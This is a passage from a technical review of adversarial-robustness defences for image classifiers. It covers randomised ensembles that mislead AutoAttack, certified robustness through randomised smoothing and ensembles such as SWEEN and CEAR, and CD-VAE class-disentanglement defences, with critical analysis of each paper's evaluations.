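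Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did reduce the model's accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then trained three such models and had one of them, chosen at random, answer each query, which raised accuracy under Square Attack to 74%. With random selection, the loss can rise after the attack tries a new patch because a different model answered, rather than because of the patch. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best ensemble of this kind on each dataset, with ordinary, undefended classifiers behind the front ends.

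| Dataset | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 96 | 74 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 86 | 54 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 82 | 63 | 0 |

All three AutoAttack scores would rival the best on RobustBench, which doesn't accept randomised models. In the most extreme case, an ensemble with lightly adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends scored 90.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made on the bare classifiers, without the front ends, cut its accuracy to 18.2%, so this ensemble had a little real robustness, but AutoAttack greatly overestimated it.

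Random choice alone does not defeat AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues built a random ensemble from three adversarially trained networks of different designs, with no front end, ordinary PGD overestimated its accuracy at about 65%. AutoAttack gave between 29% and 47%, depending on the training budget, which was slightly below its members' average accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack fails only when a defence combines masked gradients, which stop the gradient attacks, with randomness, which stops the rest.

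AutoAttack's settings make this combination easy to miss. When it detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and recommends its randomised version, which averages gradients over 20 draws but omits Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back for their tests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's headline figures come from the unmodified randomised version, so they measure robustness only to gradient attacks, even though the defence obstructs gradients.

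Both training recipes also fine-tune a pretrained network briefly at a very low learning rate, and in the multi-resolution case the apparent robustness faded with longer training. This similarity is only suggestive, but it would be consistent with such brief training mostly changing the loss close to each image and leaving the distant decision boundary where it was.

A quick check of accuracy at a budget of 1, where the attacker may replace the image completely, would have exposed the masked ensembles. Their accuracy under gradient attacks did not fall to zero even at that budget, and accuracy above chance there proves that the attack is failing.

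### Several encoders, and cleaning guided by the network's own features

Recent work still draws several predictions from one system but no longer tries to avoid adversarial training. Ballarin et al. (2025), in *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, clean an image using the network's internal representation of it as a guide, then aggregate the results into one prediction. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than earlier defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, with a modest drop in clean accuracy, and say that the defence also withstands end-to-end attacks designed for randomised systems. Ballarin et al. ran these tests on their own randomised defence, and the same kind of evidence proved unreliable for the multi-resolution ensemble.

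Ensembles of image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into features for a language model, have given less encouraging results. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the least robust encoder limited the robustness of models that combined several, even under stronger attacks. An attacker who can corrupt the weakest encoder's features apparently doesn't need to fool the others. CrossMax tried to prevent any single member from having that much influence, but the layers it combined were all weak at the usual attack budget, and a combining rule can't make an ensemble robust if none of its members is.

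## Ensembles with a provable guarantee

Like the random self-ensemble, randomised smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an image, but it uses the resulting predictions to prove how much an attacker would have to change the image to alter its classification. Later certified ensembles rely on the form of proof given in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

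### A vote over noisy copies

Let $f$ be any classifier that returns a single class. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the winning class gets a share of at least $p>\tfrac12$ of the votes, $g$ gives the same answer under every perturbation with an L2 length below

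$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of $0.5\times2.33=1.16$, and a share of 0.999 gives $0.5\times3.09=1.55$. As the share falls towards one half, the radius falls to zero.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that could have produced those votes. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that give the winning class a share $p$ of the original cloud, a linear one with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$ loses the most votes. It keeps a share of

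$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<R$. With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the share to 63% at worst, so the answer stands. The linear classifier does fail just beyond $R$, so no proof that uses only $p$ and $\sigma$ can give a larger radius.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size, a randomised one, or an ensemble.

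### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to $g$. The underlying network may still be fragile when it classifies a single copy of the image, so a deployed system has to use the vote for the guarantee to hold.

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a class when the classifier is a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to count its votes. The $p$ in the formula is a lower confidence bound on the true share. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. They allow each run at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate, which allows for about ten false certificates over 10,000 images.

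Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only $0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993$, which gives a radius of $3.81\sigma$. The certified radius therefore always stays below 1 when $\sigma=0.25$ and below 2 when $\sigma=0.5$.

For everyday predictions, a system can use far fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. An attacker may then be able to force an abstention by using a perturbation slightly shorter than $R$ to bring the vote close to even. Cohen and colleagues found that a system with noise of 0.25 abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet photographs when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

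### Why averaging enlarges the radius

A noisy copy costs the winning class a vote when the noise pushes its logit below another class's. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, analysed the difference between the two logits, the margin. If an ensemble averages the logits of $k$ similar members, the expected margin stays the same. If the correlation between any two members' margins is $r$, the variance changes by the factor

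$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

For ten members with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55, so the standard deviation falls to 74% of its former value.

If a single network gives the right class 90% of the votes and its margin is roughly normal, its mean margin is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. For the ensemble, the figure is $1.28/0.74=1.73$, which gives 95.8% of the votes, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.86. In this approximation, the radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k/(1+(k-1)r)}$, the same formula as for the boundary distance of linear members, but with the correlation $r$ in place of the cosine between their weights. The ceiling is also the same, so with $r=0.5$ the radius can grow by at most 41%, however many members the ensemble has.

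Averaging does nothing for images on which the expected margin is negative. It makes the members' wrong votes more consistent.

A single network also cannot match an ensemble by voting on more copies, because extra copies improve the estimate of $p$ without raising $p$ itself. In an example that Horváth and colleagues fitted to real networks, going from one network to 50 increased the expected certified radius by 191%, compared with 28% from giving the single network 50 times as many copies.

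The members of these smoothed ensembles differed only in their random seeds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that MNIST classifiers of this kind have largely the same adversarial weaknesses. The two results are compatible because a smoothed ensemble only needs members whose errors differ under random noise, and the proof covers adversarial attacks.

### Certified ensembles before 2026

On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, Horváth and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten ResNet-110 networks with a single network. When the networks were trained on noisy images, the ensemble raised the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero, from 0.535 to 0.648. It also raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.0% to 29.8%. The gains were smaller with better training methods. With SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, the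 average radius rose only from 0.707 to 0.730. Three to five networks gave most of the improvement.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced SWEEN, which learns a weight for each member of the ensemble. It averages probabilities, so smoothing the ensemble gives the same result as averaging the smoothed members. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, six residual networks of different depths reached an average certified radius of 0.680, compared with 0.574 for the best member. Three small networks reached 0.630, compared with 0.573 for a single ResNet-110 that had more parameters than the three combined. Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN gives no high-confidence certificate for an individual image, because its analysis ignores sampling error. However, the published scores came from Cohen's procedure with the usual failure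 probability, so the objection seems to apply more to SWEEN's theory than to its measurements.

*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for an ensemble to be certifiably robust. Zhuolin Yang's group, which also introduced TRS, then added a diversity term to training and reported higher certified L2 accuracy than earlier single models and ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because these gains are certified, they cannot come from gradient masking, as gains measured only under attack can.

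An ensemble's robustness can also be proved without noise. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) uses linear bounds on each member's margin and chooses weights so that the members' sensitivities partly cancel. With few members, equal weights do not guarantee any improvement.

An ensemble's guarantee can fail even when every member's certificates are valid. A cascading ensemble runs its members in order and returns the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) showed that the cascade's own certificates can be false. Suppose the first member cannot certify its answer on an image, and the second certifies "cat". The cascade then returns "cat" and guarantees the same answer for all images within a certain distance. But the first member may certify "dog" on one of those images, in which case the cascade returns "dog"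 there. Smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies the ensemble's combined vote.

### CEAR

CEAR (certified ensemble adversarial robustness), from Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combines smoothing with several older defences. Training has two components:

- Each of five student networks trains on images with its own noise level, drawn from between half and one and a half times a base value. For a base of 0.5, that means between 0.25 and 0.75.
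- The students learn from a teacher network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. The teacher divides its logits by a temperature between 2 and 6, a different one for each student, which spreads its probabilities across similar classes.

When classifying, CEAR also adds noise to the input of each student, partly to obstruct gradient attacks.

It then combines the students' probabilities in one of two ways. The geometric median picks the probability vector $q$ with the smallest total distance to the members' vectors $p_i$:

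$$\hat q=\arg\min_q\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|q-p_i(x)\|_2 .$$

A confident minority has little influence on it. If three members give "cat" 60% and two give "dog" 100%, the average favours "dog" by 64% to 36%, but the geometric median is the majority's own prediction. (In its account of running time, the paper instead describes averaging log-probabilities. That would be a geometric mean, which a single extreme member can dominate.)

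The alternative is an average with fixed weights proportional to each member's certified accuracy on validation images. Members with certified accuracies between 42% and 50% would get weights of roughly 0.18 to 0.22, so the result is close to an unweighted average.

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, in per cent. The geometric-median version shown here trains all its members at the same noise level.

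| Noise | L2 radius | Plain smoothing | SWEEN | CEAR, geometric median | CEAR, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 93 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 77 | 84 | 85 | 75 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 39 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 20 |

The geometric median does better than fixed weights at small radii but worse at large ones. Sadig and colleagues attribute this to confidence, arguing that a median preserves a clear consensus while weighting helps when some members have become unreliable. The choice of rule matters less than they suggest. At a noise level of 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, a majority vote among students trained with varied noise certified 56% of digits, two percentage points below fixed weights.

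On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in many classes, the fixed-weight version certified 26% of images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 18% for SWEEN and 13% for plain smoothing.

CEAR's lead over SWEEN is doubtful on CIFAR-10, because its baselines are much weaker than those in SWEEN's own paper. These are the certified accuracies, in per cent, with noise of 0.5:

| Source and model | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
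|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadig: plain smoothing | 64 | 38 | 15 | 5 |
| Sadig: SWEEN | 68 | 44 | 20 | 8 |
| Sadig: CEAR, geometric median | 70 | 44 | 25 | 11 |
| Liu, Feng: one ResNet-110 | 68.7 | 46.7 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Liu, Feng: SWEEN, six networks | 71.7 | 53.9 | 31.0 | 15.3 |

CEAR's ensemble of five ResNet-110 networks does about as well as the single ResNet-110 that Liu, Feng and colleagues trained, and clearly worse than their ensemble. CEAR may still improve on SWEEN when both use the same training setup, but the figures don't show that it has the best certified accuracy.

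The paper does not state the number of noisy copies or the failure probability, and a few entries look like mistakes. On TinyImageNet, the certified accuracy of plain smoothing rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows, which is impossible. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the fixed-weight version certifies 5% of images at a radius of 2, or $4\sigma$, but every other result at $4\sigma$ is zero, as the sampling limit would require.

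### CEAR under attack

Sadig and colleagues also attacked the models with three of AutoAttack's four components, leaving out Square Attack. At an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time against CEAR with fixed weights, 60.1% against SWEEN and 96.6% against plain smoothing. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, the rates were 44.6%, 56.3% and 99.8%. On MNIST with an L2 budget of 1, the rates were almost equal, at 10.6%, 11.2% and 12.2%.

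These rates are weaker evidence than the certified results. The attacker targeted one ensemble member at a time, so the ensembles faced transferred examples while the plain smoothed network faced a direct attack. That alone could explain most of the gap between 46.0% and 96.6%. CEAR also adds noise at test time to obscure gradients, but the paper doesn't report averaging gradients over that noise. An attack that targeted all members jointly and averaged over the noise (expectation over transformation) would probably succeed more often.

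No such attack can lower the certified L2 figures, apart from the small allowance for sampling error. But those figures don't cover the L-infinity attacks, because a budget of 0.2 on MNIST permits an L2 change of up to 5.6, and the largest radius in CEAR's tables is 2.

### The price of a proof

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a ResNet-110. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take about 42 hours. An ensemble multiplies the work by the number of members. SWEEN with six networks needs 600,600 network evaluations per image. Stopping early when the first members give high-confidence predictions cut this to about 350,000 and lowered the average certified radius only from 0.680 to 0.672.

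Horváth and colleagues saved much more computation for a radius fixed in advance. Their procedure starts with 100 copies and moves on to 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 only while the result remains uncertain. It divides the permitted failure probability among the four stages, so the overall guarantee is unchanged. They also skip the remaining members on any copy where the first few agree. The guarantee still holds because the ensemble with this shortcut is itself a base classifier, and the vote certifies that classifier. Together these changes reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 55. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reduces the computation the members need by giving a single network several output heads.

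The noise also lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the best CEAR version gets 79%, 70% and 47% at the same noise levels, while an undefended network gets about 95%. Ensembling recovers only a few percentage points of the lost accuracy.

The guarantee is weakest for L-infinity. An L2 radius of $R$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, so a radius of 1.55 on MNIST covers a change of 0.055 per pixel, less than a fifth of the usual budget of 0.3. Covering the whole budget would take an L2 radius of 8.4. With 100,000 noisy copies, that requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 2.2, more than twice the range from black to white, which would leave little of the digit visible. Other kinds of noise don't easily solve this, since Horváth and colleagues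 cite proofs that for norms above L2 the achievable radius shrinks quickly as the number of pixels grows.

The conversion is less of a problem on CIFAR-10, where the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits an L2 change of at most 1.74. Horváth's ensemble of ten SmoothAdv networks certified 25.0% of a 500-image sample at an L2 radius of 1.75, so it is also provably robust on at least those images at the L-infinity budget. The small five-layer network on RobustBench has a higher proved accuracy at that budget. Interval-based certified training, which bounds the logits directly, is the more common way to get L-infinity proofs.

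## Separating class information in the pixels

Ensembles leave the attacker's change in the image and try to outvote it or average it out, whereas class disentanglement tries to keep it from reaching the classifier. The most literal way to do this is to split the pixel values themselves. *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a class-disentangled variational autoencoder (CD-VAE) to split each image into two images that add up to the original. One contains the details that a classifier relies on most, and the other contains the rest, which the defence uses for classification.

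### How CD-VAE learns the split

A VAE compresses the image $x$ and returns a reconstruction $G(x)$. Subtracting this from the original leaves a remainder, $R(x)=x-G(x)$, and a classifier $D$ has to predict the class from the remainder alone. The VAE and the classifier train together on

$$\min\ \mathbb E\big[L_G+\gamma L_D\big],\qquad L_D=-\log D(R(x))[y],$$

where $L_G$ is the usual VAE loss (reconstruction error plus a weighted KL term) and $D(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct class. The paper calls $R(x)$ the class-essential part and $G(x)$ the class-redundant part.

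The two losses compete because whatever $G$ reproduces is removed from the remainder given to the classifier. A perfect reconstruction would leave the classifier a blank image, while a VAE that always returned flat grey would leave it nearly all the information in the image but have a very high reconstruction loss. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two losses.

As a simplification, suppose an image consists of separate components. Leaving one of them out of $G(x)$ adds $e$ to the reconstruction loss but passes it to the classifier, which lowers the classification loss by $b$. This reduces the total loss when $\gamma b>e$. Say a dog's nose has $e=0.5$ and $b=0.5$, while the outline of its body has $e=20$ and $b=0.6$. With $\gamma=2$, the nose moves to the remainder ($1.0>0.5$) and the outline stays in $G(x)$ ($1.2<20$), although the outline is more informative about the class.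 With $\gamma=0.2$, both stay in $G(x)$. The remainder therefore receives the features with the most class information per unit of pixel change, which are also the ones that an attacker limited to small perturbations can alter most easily.

The learned images are consistent with this account. On restricted ImageNet, a 203-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, $R(x)$ contained only sparse details, such as dogs' noses and tongues, when $\gamma$ was small. Raising $\gamma$ added more features to $R(x)$ and made $G(x)$ blurrier, though $G(x)$ kept colours and overall shapes. But $R(x)$ also contains any fine detail that the VAE lacks the capacity to reproduce, whether or not it relates to the class.

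*FedFed* (2023) applies the same kind of subtraction to federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. It separates the features a classifier needs from the bulk of the image, which contains most of the private information.

### Where the perturbations end up

Yang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the original images, on the remainders and on the reconstructions, and tested each on all three. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, with $\gamma=2$.

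| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on $x$ | Tested on $R(x)$ | Tested on $G(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $x$ | 96.0 | 92.7 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | $R(x)$ | 95.8 | 96.2 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | $G(x)$ | 51.8 | 25.7 | 75.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | $x$ | 82.5 | 11.2 | 65.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | $R(x)$ | 63.3 | 82.1 | 5.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | $G(x)$ | 44.5 | 1.7 | 74.1 |

The "class-redundant" part is enough to classify about three quarters of the images on either dataset, so the split leaves class information in $G(x)$. On CIFAR-10, the split mostly removes the features that an ordinary classifier uses.

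They then ran PGD against an ordinary classifier at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and put the clean and attacked images through the same CD-VAE. The difference between the two reconstructions is the part of the perturbation that reaches $G(x)$. These are the average L2 lengths, in the paper's rescaled pixel units:

| Attacked classifier | Whole perturbation | Change in $G(x)$ | Change in $R(x)$ |
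|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 39.1 | 16.6 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.60 | 1.11 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 6.57 | 4.14 | 4.68 |

(The change in $R(x)$ can be longer than the whole perturbation because the changes in the two parts can partly cancel.)

For ordinary classifiers, an attack mostly changes the remainder, $R(x)$. The difference is even larger relative to the size of each part. On restricted ImageNet, the attack changes $G(x)$ by about 4% of its length and $R(x)$ by about 32%. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the attacked classifier ignores the class information in $G(x)$, so changing that information would not help the attack.

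The paper's explanation fits CIFAR-10, where the ordinary classifier is not much better than chance on $G(x)$. It does not fit restricted ImageNet, where the ordinary classifier is far more accurate on $G(x)$ than on $R(x)$ but the perturbation still goes mainly into $R(x)$. Accuracy on half an image is an imperfect measure of what a classifier uses, since neither half looks like the training data, but the explanation predicts the opposite pattern for restricted ImageNet.

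Compression could explain the results on both datasets. A VAE that compresses an image into a few variables will tend to lose faint, fine-grained noise of any kind. Repeating the measurement with random noise of the same size would test this, as would using a plain VAE trained without the classifier. The paper reports neither control.

The averages also understate how unstable $G(x)$ is. On restricted ImageNet, the attack changes no pixel of $x$ by more than 0.14 in the rescaled units, but the largest change to a pixel of $G(x)$ averages 0.39. The network there is a VQ-VAE, which replaces each compressed value with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A small change to the image can make a different entry the nearest, which probably explains the larger changes in $G(x)$.

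With the same CD-VAE, the perturbation against the adversarially trained classifier is only 17% longer, but it changes $G(x)$ nearly four times as much. Yang and colleagues think this may help explain why adversarially trained networks are hard to fool, since an attacker has to disturb both parts. It also means that a perturbation within the ordinary budget can change $G(x)$ when the attacked classifier relies on information there.

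### Detecting attacks in the remainder

If perturbations concentrate in $R(x)$, a detector of adversarial examples should find them more easily there than in the whole image. Yang and colleagues took three existing detectors and gave them $R(x)$ in place of $x$. Kernel density estimation checks whether a network's internal features for an image lie close to those of the training images. Local intrinsic dimensionality looks at how the distances to an image's nearest neighbours are distributed. The Mahalanobis detector fits Gaussian distributions to the features $f(x)$ of clean images and computes

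$$M(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

the distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, where $\Sigma$ is the features' covariance matrix. A large distance suggests an attack.

The table gives true negative rates, in per cent, at a true positive rate of 95%. Detection papers usually count clean images as positives, so the true negative rate is the share of adversarial images the detector catches while accepting 95% of clean ones.

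| Dataset and attack | Detector | On $x$ | On $R(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD (L-infinity) | Kernel density | 73.1 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (L-infinity) | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 71.5 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (L-infinity) | Mahalanobis | 77.2 | 99.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet, single-step | Kernel density | 8.8 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, attacker knows detector (L-infinity) | Mahalanobis | 27.6 | 59.3 |
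| CIFAR-10, attacker knows detector (L2) | Mahalanobis | 27.2 | 88.0 |

The gains are large, but the two columns differ in more than the input. The detectors on $R(x)$ use features from CD-VAE's own classifier, and the adversarial examples target that classifier. The detectors on $x$ use an ordinary classifier. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the different classifier and the different attacks on it.

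In the last two rows, the attack raises the classification loss and lowers the Mahalanobis distance at the same time. Using $R(x)$ still helps a great deal, but about 41% of the L-infinity examples get past the detector, compared with 1% when the attacker ignored it. The paper doesn't report how many steps this attack used or whether its gradients passed through the VAE. If they did not, a better attack would probably get more examples through.

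A detector that reacts to faint detail in $R(x)$ may also reject unattacked photographs with ordinary camera noise, a case these tests did not cover. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) addresses this problem with a conditional VAE, which reconstructs the image given the class that the classifier predicted. If an attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the VAE has to reconstruct the image as an 8, and the result should match the input poorly. Random noise that doesn't change the prediction should not cause this mismatch.

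### Classifying from the reconstruction

The defence discards the remainder and classifies $G(x)$. Yang and colleagues first tested it in what they call a grey-box setting, where the attacker has the ordinary classifier but not the CD-VAE. The adversarial examples therefore target a different system from the one that classifies them.

On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 77.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 and about 78% under L2 attacks. Its clean accuracy was 86.8%, 9.2 percentage points below the ordinary classifier's. On restricted ImageNet, it kept 52.5% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, and clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 65.3%. The ordinary classifier also had 65.3% accuracy on $G(x)$ in the earlier experiment, although the paper gives a different $\gamma$ for each. The ImageNet defence may have used the ordinary classifier on reconstructed images, or one of the stated settings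 may be wrong.

The CIFAR-10 defence uses $\gamma=0.002$, a thousandth of the value in the cross-training experiment. With so little weight on the classification loss, training puts little pressure on the VAE to leave class information out of $G(x)$, so the defence is probably close to ordinary compression followed by a classifier. It would be useful to know how a plain VAE performs in the same test.

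StAdv was much more effective than the other attacks, leaving 19.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.8% on restricted ImageNet. It bends the image slightly, moving pixels instead of changing their brightness. Since $G(x)$ keeps shapes and colours, a distorted shape should survive the reconstruction.

The table compares several CIFAR-10 defences in the grey-box test and in a white-box test, where the attacker knows the whole system and uses AutoAttack. Accuracies are percentages, and the L-infinity budget is 8/255. HGD and APE-GAN are earlier defences that use a trained network to clean the image before an ordinary classifier processes it.

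| Defence | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| HGD | 80.8 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| APE-GAN | 90.9 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| CD-VAE, trained on clean images | 86.8 | 77.1 | not reported |
| CD-VAE, adversarially trained | 81.2 | not reported | 40.5 |

CD-VAE scores 25 points higher than adversarial training in the grey-box column, but the comparison is almost certainly unequal. Adversarial training scores nearly the same in both tests, which suggests that the attacker targeted that network directly each time. CD-VAE, HGD and APE-GAN faced only transferred examples. HGD came within about a point of CD-VAE in the grey-box test, then fell to zero accuracy against an attacker who knew about the cleaning network. The table lacks a white-box result for the clean-trained CD-VAE, which would be more important than any number it includes.

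### An attacker who differentiates through G

The perturbations in the original experiment targeted a classifier that, at least on CIFAR-10, largely ignores $G(x)$. The small change in $G(x)$ is therefore weak evidence of how well $G(x)$ would withstand an attacker who tried to change it.

A linear example shows the gap. Suppose an image consists of two values $(a,b)$, and $G$ keeps $a$ and leaves $b$ in the remainder. The most efficient L2 attack on an ordinary classifier with weights $(1,10)$ changes the two values in proportion to those weights, so a perturbation of length 1 changes $a$ by 0.10 and $b$ by 0.995. By the paper's measure, $G(x)$ is almost unchanged. But a classifier that takes only $G(x)$ as input depends on $a$ alone, so its attacker can apply the whole perturbation to $a$, changing it by 1 instead of 0.10.

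In a deep network, the gradient does this automatically. If $D_G$ is the classifier that reads $G(x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(D_G(G(x)),y\big)=J_G(x)^\top\,\nabla_G L,$$

where $J_G(x)$ contains the derivatives of $G$'s output with respect to the pixels. Multiplying by $J_G^\top$ removes every direction to which $G$ does not respond, at least to first order, so the attack spends its budget on changes that get through.

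Yang and colleagues accept this point. They write that a white-box perturbation would mainly distort $G(x)$, and they offer a special form of adversarial training as the remedy. It has three steps:

1. Starting from a CD-VAE trained on clean images, generate an adversarial image $x'$ by attacking $D_G(G(x))$ through the VAE.
2. Keep $x'$ if the correct class has lost its lead in $D_G$'s prediction, or leads by no more than a chosen margin.
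3. Train the VAE on $x'$ as before, but replace the classification loss with

$$-\log D_G(G(x'))[y]\;-\;\log D(R(x'))[\tilde y],$$

where $\tilde y$ is the wrong class that $D_G$ finds most probable.

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second favours remainders that look like the wrong class, which should train the VAE to leave the misleading pattern out of $G(x')$. The paper reports no results without the second term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

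Trained in this way on L-infinity examples, CD-VAE kept 40.5% accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack, 8.5 points less than standard adversarial training in the same comparison. Its clean accuracy was 5.6 points lower than that of standard adversarial training and 14.8 points lower than that of an undefended network. Stronger adversarially trained networks have since widened the gap. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists one with 70.9% accuracy under the same attack and budget and 93.4% on clean images.

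The case for CD-VAE is stronger when the attack differs from the one used in training. Over four such attacks (L2 AutoAttack, StAdv, one that alters the image's frequencies and one that recolours it), its accuracy averaged 51.4%, compared with 50.3% for perceptual adversarial training, the best rival, and 27.2% for standard adversarial training. Including the L-infinity result would widen the lead over perceptual training from one point to three. All of these figures are upper bounds from the defenders' own tests. The paper doesn't mention expectation over transformation, which a fair attack needs if the VAE still samples at test time.

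### No independent test

No one outside the group seems to have published an adaptive attack on CD-VAE. Even Zhang and colleagues, whose defence also separates class information from the rest, though in learned variables, leave it out of their comparison. The lack of a published break is weak evidence of robustness. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and they name preprocessing as one of the features that make a defence hard to differentiate through correctly. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was also built on the VAE, and its multiple models and losses, random sampling and detection step all made it harder to evaluate.

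Later work on cleaning images before classification states more clearly what the attacker knows. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports both a grey-box test and one in which the attacker knows even the random seed. In *FlowPure* (2025), one variant does best against attackers unaware of the preprocessing and another against fully adaptive ones, so grey-box rankings don't reliably predict white-box rankings.

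Splitting the pixels by a fixed rule has a related weakness. *F²AT* (2023) separates "natural" from "perturbed" patterns by splitting each pixel value into its binary digits, on the grounds that perturbations easily contaminate the lower digits. But raising a pixel by one grey level, from 127 to 128, flips all eight digits (01111111 becomes 10000000), so an attacker who knows the rule can sometimes change the upper digits with a very small perturbation. *F²AT* uses the split to guide adversarial training and doesn't rely on it alone.

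The missing test of CD-VAE would be easy to run because its code is public. On CIFAR-10, the VAE is an ordinary convolutional network, and PGD can target $D_G(G(x))$ without approximation. On restricted ImageNet, the codebook lookup has no useful gradient, so the attacker would need BPDA.

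## Separating class information in the learned features

CD-VAE splits an image into two images. Other disentanglement defences split the features a network computes from the image into two codes, which are short lists of numbers. The class code $s$ is meant to contain whatever identifies the class, and the defence classifies from $s$ alone. The content code $z$ is meant to contain everything else needed to rebuild the image, such as the slant of a digit or the colour of a horse. (Research on image style uses "content" for nearly the opposite, the subject of the picture.)

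### Why labels are needed, and why they are not enough

Images alone cannot determine how to separate the learned features, so the separation has to come from labels or from assumptions built into the network and its loss. Suppose a decoder draws digits from two independent standard normal variables, slant $a$ and thickness $b$. The mixtures $u=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(a-b)/\sqrt2$ are also independent standard normal variables, and a decoder that first converts them back to $a$ and $b$ draws exactly the same digits. A training objective that depends only on the images therefore gives no basis for choosing one pair over the other. *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) cites a general proof of this by Francesco Locatello and colleagues.

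Using class labels trains $s$ to predict the class, but it doesn't prevent $s$ from also encoding the slant, or $z$ from also encoding the class. A defence therefore needs a further training signal, which can come from adversarial examples or from a penalty on information shared by the two codes.

A defence can separate class information perfectly on ordinary images and still not be robust. Suppose one pixel is always 0.50 in class A and 0.52 in class B, and the other pixels don't depend on the class. An encoder that computes $s=100\,(x_1-0.51)$ gets $-1$ for every A and $+1$ for every B. This class code predicts the label perfectly and is independent of everything else in the image, yet changing that one pixel by 0.02 flips it. Robustness depends on how far an encoder's output can move when someone chooses the input, and disentanglement on natural images doesn't limit that.

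### Aligning the features of clean and attacked images

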